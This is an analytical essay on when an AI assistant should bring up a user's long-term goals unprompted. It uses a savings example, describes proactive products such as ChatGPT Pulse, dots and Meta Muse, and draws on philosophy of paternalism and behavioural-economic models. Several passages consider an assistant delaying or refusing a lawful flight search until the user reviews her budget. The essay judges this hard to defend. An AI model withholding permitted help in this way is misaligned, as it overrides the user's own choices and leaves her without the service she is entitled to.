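# When an AI assistant should raise a user's long-term goals without being asked

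## What it means for an assistant to raise a goal uninvited

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers or carries out requests made in ordinary language. The better-known assistants can also keep a record of what a user told them in earlier conversations. A user can mention in winter a goal for the end of the year, and the assistant will still have a record of it when she asks for something different in summer. Most such requests have nothing to do with the goal, some help her reach it, and a few set her back. For those few, the assistant's designers have to decide whether it should mention the goal.

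A goal reminder is a message in which the assistant raises a user's long-term aim that the user did not bring up on that occasion. It is narrower than unrequested advice in general. A tip that the same flight costs less on a Thursday is not a goal reminder, because it concerns the task in hand. An alarm that a user set for herself may concern a long-term aim, but she asked for it. In a goal reminder, the aim is the user's, but the assistant, and ultimately the company that built it, decides to raise it at that moment.

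### Nadia's weekend away

Suppose Nadia tells her assistant in January that she wants to save 6,000 euros by December for a nursing course. In June, she asks it to find flights for a weekend trip that will cost 900 euros in total. She does not mention the course.

Saving 6,000 euros over the year means saving 500 a month, so the weekend costs nearly two months of savings. If Nadia has kept pace, she has about 3,000 euros by the end of June. If she pays for the trip out of that, she has to save 3,900 euros in the next six months, or 650 a month instead of the 500 she had planned. That is a setback, but she could make it up.

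The assistant can do this sum easily, but the sum rests on guesses. Nadia may be well ahead of her plan. In January she may already have budgeted for a holiday without saying so, or her sister may be paying. She may have given up on nursing in April. Unless she has connected her bank account or kept the assistant up to date, it has only one remark from January and one request from June to work from.

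It could respond in at least five ways, listed here from the least intrusive to the most:

1. Find the flights and say nothing about the course.
2. Find the flights and add one sentence, for example that the trip comes to 15 percent of what she wanted to save for the course.
3. Raise the course before helping, perhaps by asking whether the trip fits her savings plan, and search for flights once she has answered.
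4. Find the flights without comment and message her about the savings plan on another day.
5. Delay the search, or refuse to do it until she has gone over her budget.

One part of this order is debatable. Someone might well prefer a message next Tuesday to a question they must answer before seeing the flight fares. The message ranks higher here because it reaches Nadia at work or at dinner, on a day when she has not opened the assistant, whereas the question comes while she is using it.

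People mostly disagree about whether the middle three options are help or meddling. All three leave the decision with Nadia but change what she has in mind when she makes it. Saying nothing, as an ordinary flight-search site does, is not an intrusion, though it arguably wastes what the assistant knows. Withholding help is hard to defend when an adult wants to spend her own money on something lawful that hurts nobody else.

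They also differ in how much they interfere with Nadia's request. She can skip a sentence that comes after the fares, but she has to deal with a question that comes before them, so even a friendly question slightly delays what she asked for. A message on another day doesn't affect her request and could come at a more useful time, such as payday, but it requires an assistant that can start a conversation.

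### Five terms

A *stated goal* is a long-term aim that the user has told the assistant about in her own words. Nadia's is to have 6,000 euros by December for a nursing course. If she had only looked up nursing schools a few times and the assistant had guessed the goal from that, it would not be a stated goal, and the assistant would have much less reason to remind her of it.

A *revealed preference* is a preference that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. If Nadia books the trip, her revealed preference is for the weekend over whatever else she could have bought with the 900 euros. That one booking is poor evidence of anything broader, such as that she no longer wants to be a nurse.

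A *reflective preference* is what a person would endorse wanting after calm and informed thought. Nobody can observe it directly, and it may differ from the stated goal, even though a savings plan sounds more thoughtful than a weekend away. Nadia's remark in January and her request in June are both evidence of her reflective preference. She may have named her savings figure in a burst of New Year resolve, and after five months without a day off she might, on reflection, stand by the trip.

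*Paternalism* means interfering with people, or substituting one's own judgment for theirs, for their own good and without their consent. An assistant that hides the fares until Nadia has reviewed her budget is clearly paternalistic. The single sentence under the fares is harder to classify. It blocks nothing and appeals to her own aim, but someone other than Nadia has judged that she needed to hear it then. If she had said in January that she wanted a warning before any purchase above 200 euros, the same sentence in June would carry out her instructions. Consent of this kind, given before the occasion and on stated terms, is *advance permission*.

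### Assistants that can speak first

An assistant that only answers cannot start a conversation on another day. A *proactive assistant* can send a message or start a task without a request, and as of December 2026 two of the largest technology companies sell or promote one to the general public. Microsoft tried an earlier version of the idea with Clippy, a cartoon paperclip that came with Office 97 and popped up to offer help, famously when someone began typing what looked like a letter. So many users disliked it that Microsoft switched it off by default in Office XP and later removed it.

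The closer precedent is ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI released as a preview to Pro subscribers on 25 September 2025. Each night it ran research based on the user's chats, stored memory and feedback, and the next day it showed the results as cards on the user's phone. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) includes the example of a card with next steps toward "a longer-term goal such as training for a triathlon". For a user who had not mentioned the triathlon that day, this card would be a goal reminder.

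Pulse delivered suggestions and drafts, so users had little to approve. They could control what it used and showed them. Pulse had no access to Gmail or Google Calendar unless the user turned it on, and users could ask for particular topics, rate each card with a thumb up or down, and delete the record of their ratings. OpenAI warned that Pulse might offer tips for a project the user had already finished, which is the same mistake as reminding Nadia of a course she dropped in April. Many of the college students who tried the feature early began to find it useful only once they started telling ChatGPT what they wanted to see. This is OpenAI's summary of its own testers and includes no figures, but it suggests that people may find reminders more useful when they have had a say in them.

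Some goals in such a system are inferred from patterns in a user's chats rather than stated. Simo, in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, wrote on OpenAI's behalf that Pulse would learn the user's goals over time, with the user remaining in control. Nadia could fairly object to hearing an inferred goal quoted back to her as her own. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* raised a simpler worry at the time about how often anyone would want the assistant to contact them unprompted.

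OpenAI went further a year later, on 29 September 2026, when it launched *dots*, which its *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". An agent here is software that carries out multi-step tasks by operating other programs. Each dot has its own computer in OpenAI's data centers and keeps working between conversations. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own, according to the *ChatGPT release notes*. A dot also starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, so a remark Nadia once made to ChatGPT could reach a dot she set up many months later.

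At first, dots were available only on OpenAI's more expensive subscriptions, and people on the Pro plan could not use them in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them to its cheaper Plus plan and to those countries. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse by making its Dots agentic*, reported this as part of a contest with Meta. So someone saving in euros on a personal plan has been able to use a dot for only a few days.

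OpenAI's dots may start a lot of work without being asked. When the user is not working with it, a dot reads through the connected apps looking for ways to help. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reported that this background work is read-only, so the dot can look things up but cannot change them. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives household examples. A dot may notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs 300 dollars less.

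A dot needs the user's approval before it does something with consequences outside the conversation. In the television example, the dot checks the store's price-match policy on its own but starts the refund request only once the user approves. Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026) relays a similar case from OpenAI's launch material, in which an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot found the omission, prepared the invoice and sent it after he agreed. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that purchases through Wallet, a payment feature that OpenAI is opening to Plus users in the United States, also need the user's approval. Users can set their own Custom Rules for what a dot does, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before a dot acts.

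The user can pause a dot at any time. A new activity view shows background work and lets the user stop or redirect it.

All these approvals concern actions such as paying, sending and claiming. Messages to the user herself are less restricted. Ortiz, who had been sceptical about agents, set up her dot with a few taps. Without typing anything more, she began to get notifications about things it had flagged, and she was impressed by them. Since 28 October, some Pro users in the United States have been able to turn on texting. OpenAI notes that the dot will then also text them "proactively with updates that may be relevant for you". The user opts in to texting but does not approve each text. It is hard to see how she could, since asking her whether she wants to hear about her savings plan already reminds her of it.

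In OpenAI's household examples, the dot brings up things that almost anybody would be glad to hear about, such as a lower bill or a refund. It never brings up an aim that the user's latest request works against. Reminding Nadia of the nursing course while she is choosing flights would do that, so even if users welcome the household messages, that is little evidence that they would welcome this kind of reminder.

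Some of the missing information may soon be easier to get. ChatGPT's Finances feature lets users connect their bank accounts, understand their spending and find ways to save, and in October OpenAI began opening it to free users in the United States. An assistant with that access could check whether Nadia had 3,000 euros in June, but it could not tell from her balance whether she wanted the course.

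Meta announced its own agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Muse looks like a text-message thread, and Meta designed it to be more proactive and to work over longer periods than a typical chatbot, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Of the three products, Muse is the closest to Nadia's case, at least as advertised. Meta promises on its website, as quoted by The National (2026), that when a user gives Muse a goal, it builds an action plan, "tracks your progress and proactively takes tasks off your ...". As for user control, Meta stresses that users choose which apps and services Muse can access and can disconnect them at any time.

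Social Media Today reported that Muse also connects to the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles, and can help plan trips, book tickets and handle purchases. The same assistant might therefore be tracking Nadia's savings and selling her the weekend trip, which matters when considering how its maker earns money. If she had entered the 6,000 euros as a goal for Muse to track, she would have invited some messages about it, but it is much less clear that she would have invited one during a flight search.

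There are three positions on what the assistant should do in June. The first is that it should wait to be asked, so it should find the flights and not mention the course unless Nadia does. The second is that it should speak up for considered goals, mentioning the course if there is good reason to think Nadia would, on reflection, still put it ahead of the trip. The third is that it should speak only with advance permission, raising her savings only if Nadia agreed beforehand to hear about them, and only on the terms she agreed to.

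## The case for waiting to be asked

An assistant that waits to be asked lets Nadia decide when to discuss her own plans. It still remembers what she said in January, and if she asks whether she can afford the weekend, it works out the answer for her.

### Mill's two grounds

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave two main reasons in *On Liberty* (1859) for leaving adults to run their own lives. One is that the most ordinary man or woman knows far more about his or her own feelings and circumstances than anybody else can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, and which they may apply to the wrong case even when they are true. Mill thought that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it probably does so "wrongly, and in the wrong place".

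Nadia's assistant is an outsider in this sense. If her sister is paying for the trip, a sentence about savings is useless but does little harm. If she gave up nursing in April because she failed the entrance exam, the same sentence could spoil her evening. OpenAI similarly acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on how the company writes rules for its models, that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation". Even people who favor nudges accept part of Mill's point. A nudge arranges a choice so that people lean toward one option but remain free to take another. Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that nudgers think people who reject a nudge "may well have good or legitimate reasons" for doing so.

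The argument that an assistant knows too little about a user to raise goals unasked gets weaker as the assistant learns more, for instance from a connected bank account. But whether a reminder would help Nadia also depends on how much she still wants the course and how badly she needs a weekend off, which her bank account does not show.

Mill's other reason would apply even if the assistant were always right. People exercise judgment only by making choices, he argued, and judgment, like a muscle, improves only with use. He also thought a person's own way of arranging her life has value simply because it is hers. On this view, keeping a savings plan in mind through five months of temptation is part of carrying it out, and an assistant that brings up the plan at every purchase takes over some of that work.

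Some writers on technology share the worry. In *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults*, London, Razin and colleagues review earlier work suggesting that proactive systems can weaken users' sense of agency, and that handing tasks to a machine can erode attention and skill. They are concerned with older people whose memory is declining, so this is at most weak evidence about Nadia. Most of us are happy to let calendars and shopping lists remember things for us. Nadia wants to be a nurse, and she can do that without getting better at remembering savings targets. Mill's argument seems to me much stronger when applied to deciding whether nursing is worth giving up holidays for than to remembering a figure.

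Mill allowed unsolicited advice. He wrote that advice and exhortation "may be offered to him, even obtruded on him, by others", as long as the person remains the final judge. He would probably have allowed the single sentence under the fares. Anyone who uses his argument to defend waiting has to show that an assistant differs from the friends and neighbors Mill had in mind.

A neighbor is only one of many people Nadia hears from, and she can avoid him. The assistant is different because she is using it to book the trip, it has a record of what she told it, and one company decides how it behaves toward a very large number of people. She may also have mentioned the course in January only to get help comparing nursing schools. If the assistant uses remarks like that months later to comment on her spending, she may tell it less, and then it will be worse at the things she does ask for. It is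 unclear how many people would react this way, but the harm would not show up in any single conversation.

### The assistant as a tool

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave (OpenAI, 2025). Its first general principle includes the sentence "The AI assistant is fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers." OpenAI adds that it aims to maximize users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. The wording comes from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no changes to the passages discussed here in the revisions of December 2025 and August 2026, though both revisions included small edits that the notes do not itemize.

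The person using a tool decides what it is for. A carpenter using a drill does not expect it to comment on whether the shelf is a good idea, and if Nadia is using a tool to find flights, it is natural to judge it by whether it finds good ones. OpenAI builds some of this restraint into the Spec. The Spec gives as many instructions as possible the lowest level of authority, "guideline", which lets users override them through context alone, and one stated reason is to "avoid being paternalistic". It also bars the assistant from adopting its own objectives, including generating revenue for OpenAI.

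But OpenAI also instructs the assistant, in a section called "Highlight possible misalignments", to "briefly and respectfully note this discrepancy" when a conversation may conflict with the user's broader, long-term goals. The accompanying example is close to Nadia's case. A user who is tired of missing out on promotions plans to quit the next day and asks for a resignation letter. The user has previously named saving for a home and a stable income as a top priority. OpenAI approves a reply in which the assistant recalls this, pauses before drafting the letter, warns that quitting could delay the down payment and suggests other paths. It marks a reply that simply supplies a professional letter as a violation.

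This is the third of Nadia's five options, raising the goal before helping, which is stronger than the second. Quitting a job without another source of income is a much bigger step than a 900-euro weekend, so the example does not commit OpenAI to interrupting her flight search. The section also contains limits that a defender of waiting would welcome. In most situations the assistant should simply help with the task, it should respect the user's decision once the user understands the concern, and it should never become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative". A defender of waiting would be less likely to welcome the instruction to assume by default that users' long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking, since the user may not have stated any of these goals.

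Not mentioning the course isn't dishonest unless Nadia has forgotten her savings target or misjudged the sum. OpenAI counts it as a lie of omission when the assistant deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth, but Nadia already knows about the target because she set it herself.

Calling an assistant a tool does not by itself show that it should wait to be asked. A car is a tool, and its fuel gauge gives drivers information they did not request. Unlike a goal reminder, though, the gauge sits in the same place for every driver and shows the state of the car, not the driver's resolutions. An assistant could offer something similar, such as a savings page that Nadia can open whenever she likes. That would make asking very easy while letting her choose when to do it.

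Describing the assistant as a tool may also be inaccurate. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticized an early 2025 version for its implicit assumption "that we are only dealing with tools". An always-on agent that looks for useful work overnight is unlike most tools. A defender of waiting can fairly reply that "tool" describes how OpenAI ought to build the assistant, whatever it could become, but then the case for restraint needs reasons other than the word "tool".

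### Whether one sentence can be paternalistic

The obvious argument for waiting to be asked is the objection to paternalism. Philosophers disagree about what paternalism is, and the disagreement matters here because adding a sentence about a user's long-term goals under a list of fares doesn't force the user to do anything.

Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a widely used definition. One person acts paternalistically toward another if he interferes with her liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he believes that doing so will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

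The sentence under the fares is hard to count as interference, because Nadia sees every flight at the same price and can book as quickly as before. If it interfered with her autonomy by changing what she thinks about, so would a weather forecast for her destination. Asking her a question before showing the fares does interfere a little, and withholding the fares clearly does.

In the original story, Nadia told the assistant about the course and may have agreed to let it remember things, but she did not agree to let it raise the course when she was shopping for something else. People share facts with accountants and sisters expecting them not to bring those facts up at every opportunity.

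Whether the reminder meets Dworkin's condition depends on why the designers added it, since he requires that a belief about her good be the only reason. If they added it purely because they thought it would help users keep to their plans, it meets the condition. If they added it partly because users who track goals tend to keep their subscriptions, it does not. The reminder would then not count as paternalistic, but this hardly defends it, because the only difference is that the designers' motives were less benevolent.

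By Dworkin's definition, then, the single sentence is probably not paternalistic, because it interferes with so little. Seana Shiffrin gave a broader account in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000). In her view, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgment or agency for another person's, on a matter legitimately under that person's control, because they consider their own superior. The act need not restrict anyone's liberty or aim at the other person's welfare, so speech can qualify.

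Nadia still decides whether to fly, but the assistant has decided for her that the nursing course belongs in that decision. A defender of waiting will say that choosing what to take into account is a large part of choosing, and that Nadia had as much right to leave the course out as to include it. One could reply that she can put it out of her mind again. This reply is most convincing when the assistant adds only a line she can skim past, less so when it asks a question she must answer, and least when it raises a topic she was deliberately trying not to think about on a Friday evening.

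Shiffrin's account also requires the assistant to assume that its judgment is superior. An assistant can supply a figure because it calculates quickly without implying that it judges better than Nadia. But if it chooses the figure because she is about to make a mistake, that implication is hard to avoid.

Critics find broad definitions of this kind unhelpful. *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5*, a discussion of a book against paternalist policy, includes the complaint that the bar is "remarkably low" if helpful advice and friendly warnings count as paternalism. The book focuses instead on what separates harmless interventions from troubling ones, whatever they are called. Its criteria include whether the person invited the intervention, whether it is coercive or voluntary, and whether it comes from a public or a private body. Nadia's sentence is voluntary and private, and it gives her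 information, but she did not invite it. A defender of waiting should probably accept that this is a mild case by those standards, but it can still be wrong, particularly if an assistant repeats it every week.

### How good reasons can show disrespect

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic. Philosophers have usually treated it as the respectful way to influence a person, because it works through her own thinking. An example from Cholbi, in *Identity Threat*, helps show how it can be paternalistic. Tina loves her younger sister Ursula but does not entirely trust her judgment about big decisions. Ursula is choosing between two universities, and Tina thinks she should intervene so that Ursula picks the one that suits her. Suppose Tina only sends Ursula a long message full of true and relevant reasons.

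The argument begins with Tina's motive for writing, which is her doubt that Ursula will find the right considerations, or weigh them properly, on her own. Someone could send the same message for a different reason, such as having just visited one of the universities and learned something Ursula could not have known.

Ursula then learns the facts about the universities, but she can also work out from the length of the message that her sister doubts her judgment.

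Finally, the message arrives while Ursula is still making a decision that is hers to think through. If Tina had waited a week, Ursula might have reached the same considerations on her own. Now she can only react to Tina's list. Tsai concludes that offering reasons can be paternalistic when it combines distrust, the expression of that distrust and an intrusion like this one, even though Tina has neither lied nor pressured her sister.

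Nadia's case fits this pattern only in part. If she had already weighed the trip against the course before asking for flights, the reminder cannot preempt her thinking, though it may imply that she hadn't done any. If she was still deciding, the reminder does preempt her, and Tsai's argument fits this situation best. If she had forgotten the course, there was no thinking to preempt, and she may be grateful. The assistant cannot tell which case it faces. A defender of waiting can point out that a reminder risks a slight in two cases to be useful in one, though it also matters how often each case occurs.

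Several philosophers have replied to Tsai, and they disagree with one another. A 2017 comment, *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, accepts that persuasion can be objectionable, but argues that this is because it is contrary to the person's will, not because it undermines the value of her life. This view makes a rule of silence harder to defend, because a reminder does not go against Nadia's will if she would be glad to hear about the course. The assistant instead needs a way to find out what she wants.

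Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry to improve her beliefs. Nadia was looking into fares. She was not looking into whether to travel, at least not with the assistant, so if the assistant asks about her savings, it starts a new inquiry rather than just contributing to hers.

In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) presents the strongest challenge to silence. Galley treats reasoning with people as an essential way of recognizing them as rational agents, so holding back because one distrusts how they will handle the reasons can also be paternalistic. Galley is writing about moral disagreement, and whether to spend 900 euros on a weekend is not much of a moral question, but the point still applies. An assistant that said nothing because its designers thought users too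 fragile to hear about their own budgets would be showing them little respect. Waiting is respectful only if the assistant waits because the subject is Nadia's to raise.

### Whose goal it is, and which one

The most natural reply is that becoming a nurse is Nadia's own goal. In Dworkin's terms, a weak paternalist interferes only when the means people have chosen are likely to defeat their own ends, while a strong paternalist also interferes when he thinks their ends are mistaken. Reminding Nadia of her course looks like the weak kind, if it is paternalism at all.

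The weekend trip serves a different goal from the course, perhaps rest or seeing a friend. When the assistant decides to mention the course, it is weighing one of her goals against another. If she instead asked it to move her savings into an account whose fees would cancel out the interest, it could point out the fees, and it would only be correcting how she pursues a goal.

Suppose Nadia also told the assistant in March that she was exhausted and wanted to see more of her sister. It could remind her of the savings plan when she asks for flights in June, but when she turns down a weekend away to save money, it could just as reasonably remind her that she wanted to rest. She stated both goals herself, so an assistant that mentions only the savings is favoring one over the other. Designers may well prioritize goals with numbers and deadlines simply because software can track them. I think the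 risk of favoring one goal is the best argument for waiting, because it exists even if Nadia hasn't changed her mind and the assistant has every fact right.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg shifted the focus from a person's ends to how voluntary her choice is. What he called hard paternalism permits protecting competent adults from the results of their fully voluntary choices. Soft paternalism permits intervention only when the choice is substantially nonvoluntary, for example because of ignorance or a disturbed state of mind, or when a brief intervention is necessary to find out whether it is voluntary.

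The Model Spec contains an example of the soft kind. A user who has gone two nights without sleep, and feels close to universal truths, asks for the cheapest direct flights to Iceland the next day. In the reply OpenAI approves, the assistant lists no flights and encourages the user to rest and to talk to a professional or a loved one. Many defenders of waiting could accept that reply, because the user's message contains signs that the choice may not be the user's own in the ordinary sense. Nadia's request for a weekend away in June contains no such signs.

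Feinberg's allowance for checking gives some support to raising the goal unasked. If Nadia has forgotten the savings plan, she is choosing in partial ignorance, and mentioning it in one sentence is about the gentlest way to find out. But an assistant can never rule out that a user has forgotten something, so the same reasoning would justify a reminder before almost any purchase. To stay within the spirit of soft paternalism, the assistant would need some particular sign that Nadia had forgotten.

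The wording also matters. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), contrast rational persuasion, which leaves people in control of how they evaluate their options, with nudges that exploit flaws in how people decide. Lichtenberg's *For Your Own Good* also distinguishes informing from nudging. By this standard, telling Nadia how the trip would affect her plan looks respectful, at least at first.

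The assistant could, though, accurately describe the cost of the weekend as 15 percent of Nadia's target, nearly two months of savings, or an extra 150 euros a month until December. The designers are informing her if they choose the version that helps her understand her position, but nudging her if they test all the versions on users and keep the one that stops the most bookings. Nadia cannot tell from reading the sentence how they chose it. Saying nothing avoids this problem, although a flight site that displays a countdown next to the fare still pressures her to book.

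### Whether software can have a motive

Tsai's argument starts from distrust, Shiffrin's account from a belief in one's own superior judgment, and Dworkin's definition from a belief about the other person's good. It is far from clear that an assistant has such attitudes. If it has none, it could not be paternalistic on a strict reading of these accounts, even when it refuses to show Nadia the fares. That can't be right, so the motive must come from somewhere else or matter less than these philosophers supposed.

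The designers may be partly responsible. Nobody at OpenAI wrote a sentence about Nadia's savings, but people there wrote the guidance on long-term goals and trained models toward it. OpenAI seems to accept responsibility for judgments built in this way. It says it does not want models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would put the company "in the position of adjudicating morality". The passage is about obedience, but the same reasoning applies to reminders, because a disposition that a company trains into an assistant is partly the company's choice.

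The designers' motive is less personal than Tina's, because they have never heard of Nadia and cannot distrust her in particular. They may believe only that many people lose track of savings goals, which is no more insulting than the belief behind a seat-belt chime. This weakens the charge of disrespect, but by less when the assistant uses Nadia's stored remarks to single her out, because she then experiences the general policy as a comment on her own life.

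Some philosophers think paternalism is wrong because it conveys that the actor knows better than the other person what is good for her, rather than because of coercion or motive. This view applies easily to software, since a message can convey that idea whatever produced it. "Are you sure this is a good idea?" conveys it much more strongly than "The trip comes to 15 percent of your course fund." Experiments on unrequested help can test whether users actually take offense, but a message can be condescending even to someone who does not notice.

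The message a reminder conveys seems a better guide for assistants than the designers' motive, which is evidence of how to read that message. This view also narrows the case for waiting. If a reminder is wrong mostly because of what it conveys, careful wording and placement can remove much of the problem. The remaining objection is that the assistant chose the subject.

### Losses that cannot wait

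As an exception to his own principle, Mill allowed a bystander to pull someone back from an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him, because he does not want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, Mill thought the bystander should warn him and let him decide.

Suppose Nadia told her assistant in May that the nursing school will give her place to someone else unless she pays a 2,500-euro deposit by midnight on Friday. Her connected account holds 3,000 euros. On Friday afternoon she asks the assistant to book the trip, which costs 900 euros and is nonrefundable. That would leave 2,100 euros, 400 short of the deposit. Hardly anyone would say the assistant should stay silent here. The loss is imminent and permanent, the assistant has good evidence that she has overlooked the deposit, and a warning takes her a few seconds to read.

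A warning would still be uninvited, so anyone who defends waiting has to admit that an unwanted interruption is sometimes worth it. That makes the rule a strong presumption rather than an absolute ban. The original June trip does not overcome that presumption, since Nadia could make up the money and would have six months to notice.

The presumption is harder to defend for people who have trouble remembering. London and colleagues point out that today's assistants rely on users to anticipate a need, make a plan and set the reminder. Those abilities are failing in someone with mild cognitive impairment. Healthy people face a weaker version of the same problem. Nadia can ask about her savings only when she is already thinking about them, so an assistant that waits to be asked won't help when she has forgotten them and needs it most.

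Losses that build up slowly are another difficulty. Suppose Nadia takes the 900-euro trip at the end of June, a second at the end of August and a third at the end of October, and in between saves exactly what she needs to stay on course. She needs to save 650 euros a month after the first trip, 875 after the second and 1,325 after the third, more than two and a half times her original plan. She could have recovered from the first booking, and perhaps from the second. An assistant that speaks only about imminent and irreversible losses might say nothing until the third, when her goal is nearly out of reach. She could have seen the problem on a savings page in August, if she had thought to open it.

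## The case for speaking up for considered goals

An assistant that waits to be asked could have booked all three of Nadia's trips without mentioning the course. People who think it should have spoken up, in August at the latest, usually argue that helping Nadia means serving her reflective preference and not just her latest request. The two usually agree, so most of the time the assistant should just find the flights. When they seem to conflict, it should mention the goal.

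This position depends on the claim that people's choices sometimes don't reflect what they want, which is easy to believe. It also depends on an assistant being able to tell when this has happened without substituting its own opinions for the user's, which is much harder to show.

### What a choice reveals

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers that made no claims about what goes on in their heads. If a shopper buys apples when she could have afforded the pears, she has revealed that she prefers the apples. If she is consistent, she will not buy the pears on another day when she could afford the same apples. An economist can check this from prices, budgets and purchases alone, without claiming to know the shopper's wants better than she does.

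Concluding that she is better off with the apples takes a further step, and Samuelson was wary of it. In a paper on saving over time, published a year earlier, he had disavowed any connection between welfare and the utility he was describing. Many later economists were less careful, as are designers who assume that whatever users click on is good for them.

The same choice can have different causes. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships, which could come from the person's own ambition or from social pressure. Nadia may have booked the trip because she has a settled wish to see more of her sister, or because she had a miserable week at work and saw a countdown next to the fare. Her revealed preference is for the trip in either case, but there is little reason to bring up the course unless the second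 explanation is true.

### A plan that reverses on the day

Even a person who knows all the facts can make a plan and then drop it. Suppose the nursing school offers a grant, and applying takes a whole Saturday. Measured on the same scale, the work's unpleasantness to Nadia is 6 and its benefit to her, which comes next month, is 10. Nadia has present bias, which means she gives extra weight to anything unpleasant or beneficial that happens now. In the simplest model, she counts today's amounts in full and halves everything later, whether it is a week or a month away.

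On Monday, the work and the grant both lie ahead, so she halves both:

0.5 × (10 − 6) = +2

She decides to apply on Saturday. When Saturday comes, the work counts in full and she halves only the grant:

−6 + (0.5 × 10) = −1

So she puts it off. Doing it the following Saturday still looks worth +2, so she can keep postponing the application until the deadline has passed. The flights present the opposite problem because the pleasure comes first. A weekend that is worth 8 to her and costs her 10 in the autumn comes to 0.5 × (8 − 10) = −1 in January, but to 8 − 5 = +3 on the day she leaves.

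In this model, Nadia already has the grant in mind, so merely mentioning it on Saturday wouldn't change the sum. A reminder would tip the sum toward applying only if it made the grant feel close enough that she counted it at more than 60 percent of its value, instead of half. At 70 percent, for example, applying would come to −6 + 7 = +1.

A reminder on Monday could do more, because she still favors the plan and can arrange to fill in the form with a friend. If letting the friend down on Saturday would be a loss of 2 to her and applying a loss of only 1, she will prefer to apply. Present bias is therefore a better argument for helping people early than for adding a sentence under the fares, which mainly helps someone who has forgotten the goal.

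It is not obvious which of the two judgments is Nadia's own, but economists who use this model often favor Monday's. She wanted to apply on every earlier day, and a month later, with the grant in her account, she would be glad she had. Monday's calculation also gives the work and the grant the same weighting, whereas Saturday's weighting depends on which one falls today.

But on Monday, it is easy for Nadia to commit to working on Saturday because the work is still five days away. People can also regret having been too disciplined. In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found that people's guilt about past indulgences faded over time, while their regret about missed pleasures grew. In ten years, Nadia may regret missing a weekend more than starting her course a term late.

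A broken plan is also weak evidence of present bias. If Nadia wakes up on Saturday with a migraine that raises the burden of the work to 11, she is right to skip it even if she does not discount the grant's value of 10 at all, because 10 − 11 = −1. The assistant sees only a blank form, so it can't tell whether she skipped the work because of a migraine or present bias.

### When more use means less welfare

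Companies that run online services have plenty of data on what users do but little on whether users are glad they did it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) illustrate the problem with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host, wanting to please, refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

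They then build a mathematical model of a user who looks through a series of items, such as posts or videos. Two systems make the user's decisions. System 1 is impulsive, and if an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. System 2 thinks ahead, but it can end the visit only when system 1 has lost interest. It also decides whether to open the site, taking into account how system 1 will behave there.

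The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- *W* is what the user could have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

At first the user gets something out of the visit, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then system 2 has had enough, but system 1 keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. These are worth nothing to her and cost her *W* each. Adding the phases together gives:

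average length of a visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average welfare from a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the welfare would be negative, system 2 does not open the site at all. As an illustration, let each item be worth 2, let the user's time be worth 1 per item, and set *q* at 0.8. The site then makes its items more and more moreish:

| Chance that an item hooks system 1 | Average items per visit | Average welfare per visit |
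|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| More than 5/6 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The user's visits double in length while her welfare falls from 5 to 0, but the company can measure only the length. If it increases moreishness a little more, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximizes use always leaves the user with zero welfare.

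Suppose the company had instead made its items interesting for longer, by raising *q* to 0.9 and keeping *p* at zero. Visits would again average 10 items, but the user's welfare would be 10. So a company can't tell from the average visit length alone whether its users gain a lot or nothing.

The company in this model wants to maximize its users' welfare, but it mistakenly treats their behavior as a direct measure of what they want. Moreishness is not always bad. When the more tempting items are also more valuable, use and welfare can rise together for a while before they diverge.

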